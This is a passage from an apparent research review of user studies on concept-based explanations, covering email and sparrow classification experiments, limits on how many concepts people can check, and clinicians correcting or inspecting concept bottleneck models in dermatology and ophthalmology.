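In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether photographed birds were Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. All were native English speakers from the UK, recruited online. Most people are familiar with emails but not with these sparrows. The email concepts are partly a matter of opinion, whereas the bird concepts describe visible features. When two of the researchers scored the concepts independently, they agreed on 74% of the values for the emails and 90% for the birds.

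Each task had six concepts, three for each class.

| Class | Concepts that point to it |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent email | Problem alert, time pressure, attachment interaction |
| Legitimate email | Update notification, operational tone, reply request |
| Le Conte's sparrow | Warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides |
| Savannah sparrow | Crested head, white throat, striped chest |

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

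- no help
- the model's label only
- the label and the six concepts, in boxes that were blue for a detected concept and grey for an undetected one
- the same display, but with boxes that people could click to switch a concept on or off, which made the model recompute its label

Every participant classified ten items and got no feedback. The model was right about eight of them, so anyone who always copied it would score 80%.

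### Accuracy with and without concepts

| Help given | All emails | All birds | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Concepts editable | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

People classified emails significantly better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. The concepts helped most when the model was wrong. People who saw them classified 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and people who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only the label.

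People who saw the concepts did about as well on these emails as people with no help. So the concepts seem to have kept a wrong label from misleading people, but not to have helped them spot frauds they would otherwise have missed.

For birds, only the two groups shown concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, and the gain came from the birds that the model got right. The three approximate figures in the last column are calculated from the other two bird columns, using the fact that the model was right on eight items in ten. With no help, for example, the figure is (73 − 0.8 × 74) / 0.2 = 69%. Rounding could shift each figure by four or five points, and none of the differences in this column was significant. Still, there is no sign in these figures that showing the concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes about birds.

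The results for wrong labels also depend on very few items, which the researchers drew from a pool of six emails and four photographs. In the bird study, they excluded 209 of the 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those who failed a check were in the group with no help, so the people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive. That would make the model's help look less useful than it was.

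### How often people corrected wrong concepts

People who could edit the concepts changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones in the email task, and 33% and 5% in the bird task. They were clearly responding to errors, but they left most of the wrong concepts unchanged.

One reason is that about a third of participants never clicked a box (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for birds). If they saw as many errors as everyone else, the participants who did click corrected about half of the wrong bird concepts they saw.

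Editing concepts did not improve people's answers about emails. They were right 82% of the time when they changed a concept and 83% when they did not. For birds, the figures were 88% and 79%, a significant difference. Bogani and colleagues attribute the contrast between emails and birds to the email concepts being harder to judge.

Another possible explanation is that even perfect corrections to the email model's concept scores would have improved its labels very little on average. Its accuracy was 92.3% with its own scores and 93% with the dataset's value for every concept. The same substitution raised the bird model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, so corrections could improve its labels much more.

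Excluding people who never clicked raises accuracy for birds in the editable group to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. Motivation may explain part of this benefit, since people who click may also look more carefully at the photographs. The researchers think it can't explain all of it, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement for emails.

Their supplementary tables weaken that argument. Leaving out these people raised the odds of a correct answer in both studies, though more for birds. The odds rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of the unaided group for emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for birds.

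Two of the bird concepts also had misleading names. The encoder learned "brown crown", the colour of the top of the head, from CUB's labels. To make the names easier to understand, the researchers changed this one to "crested head" and told participants that it meant a raised tuft of feathers. They also presented a concept about the nape, the back of the neck, as one about the eyebrow. A detection that looked wrong to a participant may therefore have been right about what the encoder had learned. Participants could change the score by clicking the box, but they had no way to correct the name.

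### What wrong concepts did to trust

Overall trust in the model, measured by a questionnaire with eight statements, did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a human novice than people who saw only the label. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group.

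Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. The researchers examined this for birds that the model had classified correctly. When people could see the concepts but not edit them, each additional wrong concept multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 0.72, which would lower a 90% chance of being right to about 87%. When people could edit the concepts, wrong concepts made little difference. The two effects differed significantly (p = 0.042), but neither was significant on its own, and no item had more than two wrong concepts.

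It is uncertain how far these results apply to an expert auditing a machine-written list. The participants were lay people, and the researchers chose the concepts by hand from existing datasets, although language models had supplied the concept values for the emails. The experiments tested whether people notice wrong scores, so participants did not have to object to a concept like "a Mohs hardness of 10" or notice that an important one was missing. The researchers removed the senders' addresses, a strong clue to fraud, because none of the six concepts covered them.

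### How many concepts a person can check

The researchers used only six concepts per task partly because of *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 125 online workers saw either 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images for each class instead. Those shown concepts marked which ones were present in each of ten photographs, and a program added up the scores for four possible classes. Everyone then guessed which class the model had chosen.

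| Concepts shown | Share of present concepts that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| None (example images) | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them. They were also barely better at predicting the model's choice than people who had seen only example images.

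Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base that limit mainly on a separate question that asked people to choose between shorter explanations and more accurate ones. In response, 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The recognition test did not go above 32 concepts, and performance had already dropped at 16, so the limit does not mean that people work reliably with up to 32.

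Machine-written vocabularies are far longer. The 32-concept group spent about 1.4 seconds per concept. At that pace, checking Label-free CBM's 211 bird concepts would take about five minutes per photograph, and checking LaBo's 10,000 would take about four hours.

Showing only the concepts that contribute most to a prediction can hide the ones the model missed. In the invented skin-lesion model, the clinician needed to correct "several colours", which the model had missed and which would be at the bottom of a list ranked by contribution. In the sparrow experiment, people could correct missed concepts because all six boxes were always visible.

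### Clinicians who correct concepts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM with 22 concepts gave them a second opinion, and they could correct its concept scores with sliders. Half of the doctors also saw heat maps showing which areas of the image contributed to each score. The model was right about 70% of the photographs.

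Seven of the 12 doctors made 93 changes. These generally improved the accuracy of the concept scores or left it about the same, but the model's labels mostly did not improve. Only 14 of the changes altered the label. The label predictor was a small two-layer network, so it had no single weight per concept that the doctors could use to judge which corrections would matter.

The doctors who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of the photographs correctly, and the others 78.0%. With so few doctors, the study can't rule out a useful effect. It also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the model helped.

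Furby and colleagues found that doctors agreed with the model more often when they left its concepts alone (82%) than when they changed them (66% before the changes). The researchers suggest that editing kept the doctors from trusting the model too much. But the doctors may have edited concepts where they already disagreed with the label.

In a second experiment, 104 lay people played blackjack. Those who edited concepts agreed with the model more often, but their moves did not improve significantly.

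Junior doctors diagnosing rare eye tumours gained the most. In *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked eight ophthalmologists to diagnose patients alone, then again with a CBM whose concept scores they could adjust. The six junior doctors' accuracy rose from 51.9% to 65.5%, while the two senior specialists scored 91.4% both times.

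The study does not show how much of the juniors' gain came from correcting concepts, because every group that saw the label or the concepts could also change them. Juniors using the model had an F1 of 0.55, while the model alone had 0.91, so they would have made better diagnoses by always accepting its answer.

### Clinicians who only inspect them

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas and half ordinary moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the classifier's label. Later they saw the same images with the label and an explanation, which gave a recognised sign of the diagnosis and its location. They could not edit the explanation.

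The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations always came second, so some of the gain could come from seeing the images again, though the researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier experiment with a smaller, non-significant gain in accuracy. That experiment showed dermatologists every sign the classifier predicted, including those the classifier was unsure about, while the later study showed only the most confident prediction. The researchers think the longer explanations may have confused the dermatologists. That would fit the results on how many concepts people can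 handle, but the later study also used a more accurate classifier and gave the dermatologists fewer other tasks.

Of these studies, only the eye-tumour study also had clinicians review the concept vocabulary. GPT-4 had extracted the concepts from the reports of 97 patients, and two senior ophthalmologists checked the list. They removed five concepts and added 12, for a final list of about 100. Most of their changes therefore added missing concepts, which correcting scores could not have done.

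The revision barely changed how well the model's ten highest-scoring concepts for each patient matched the doctors' annotations. Precision rose from 0.53 to 0.54 and recall fell from 0.57 to 0.55. Nobody had planted faults in the list, so the study can't show how many the two specialists missed.
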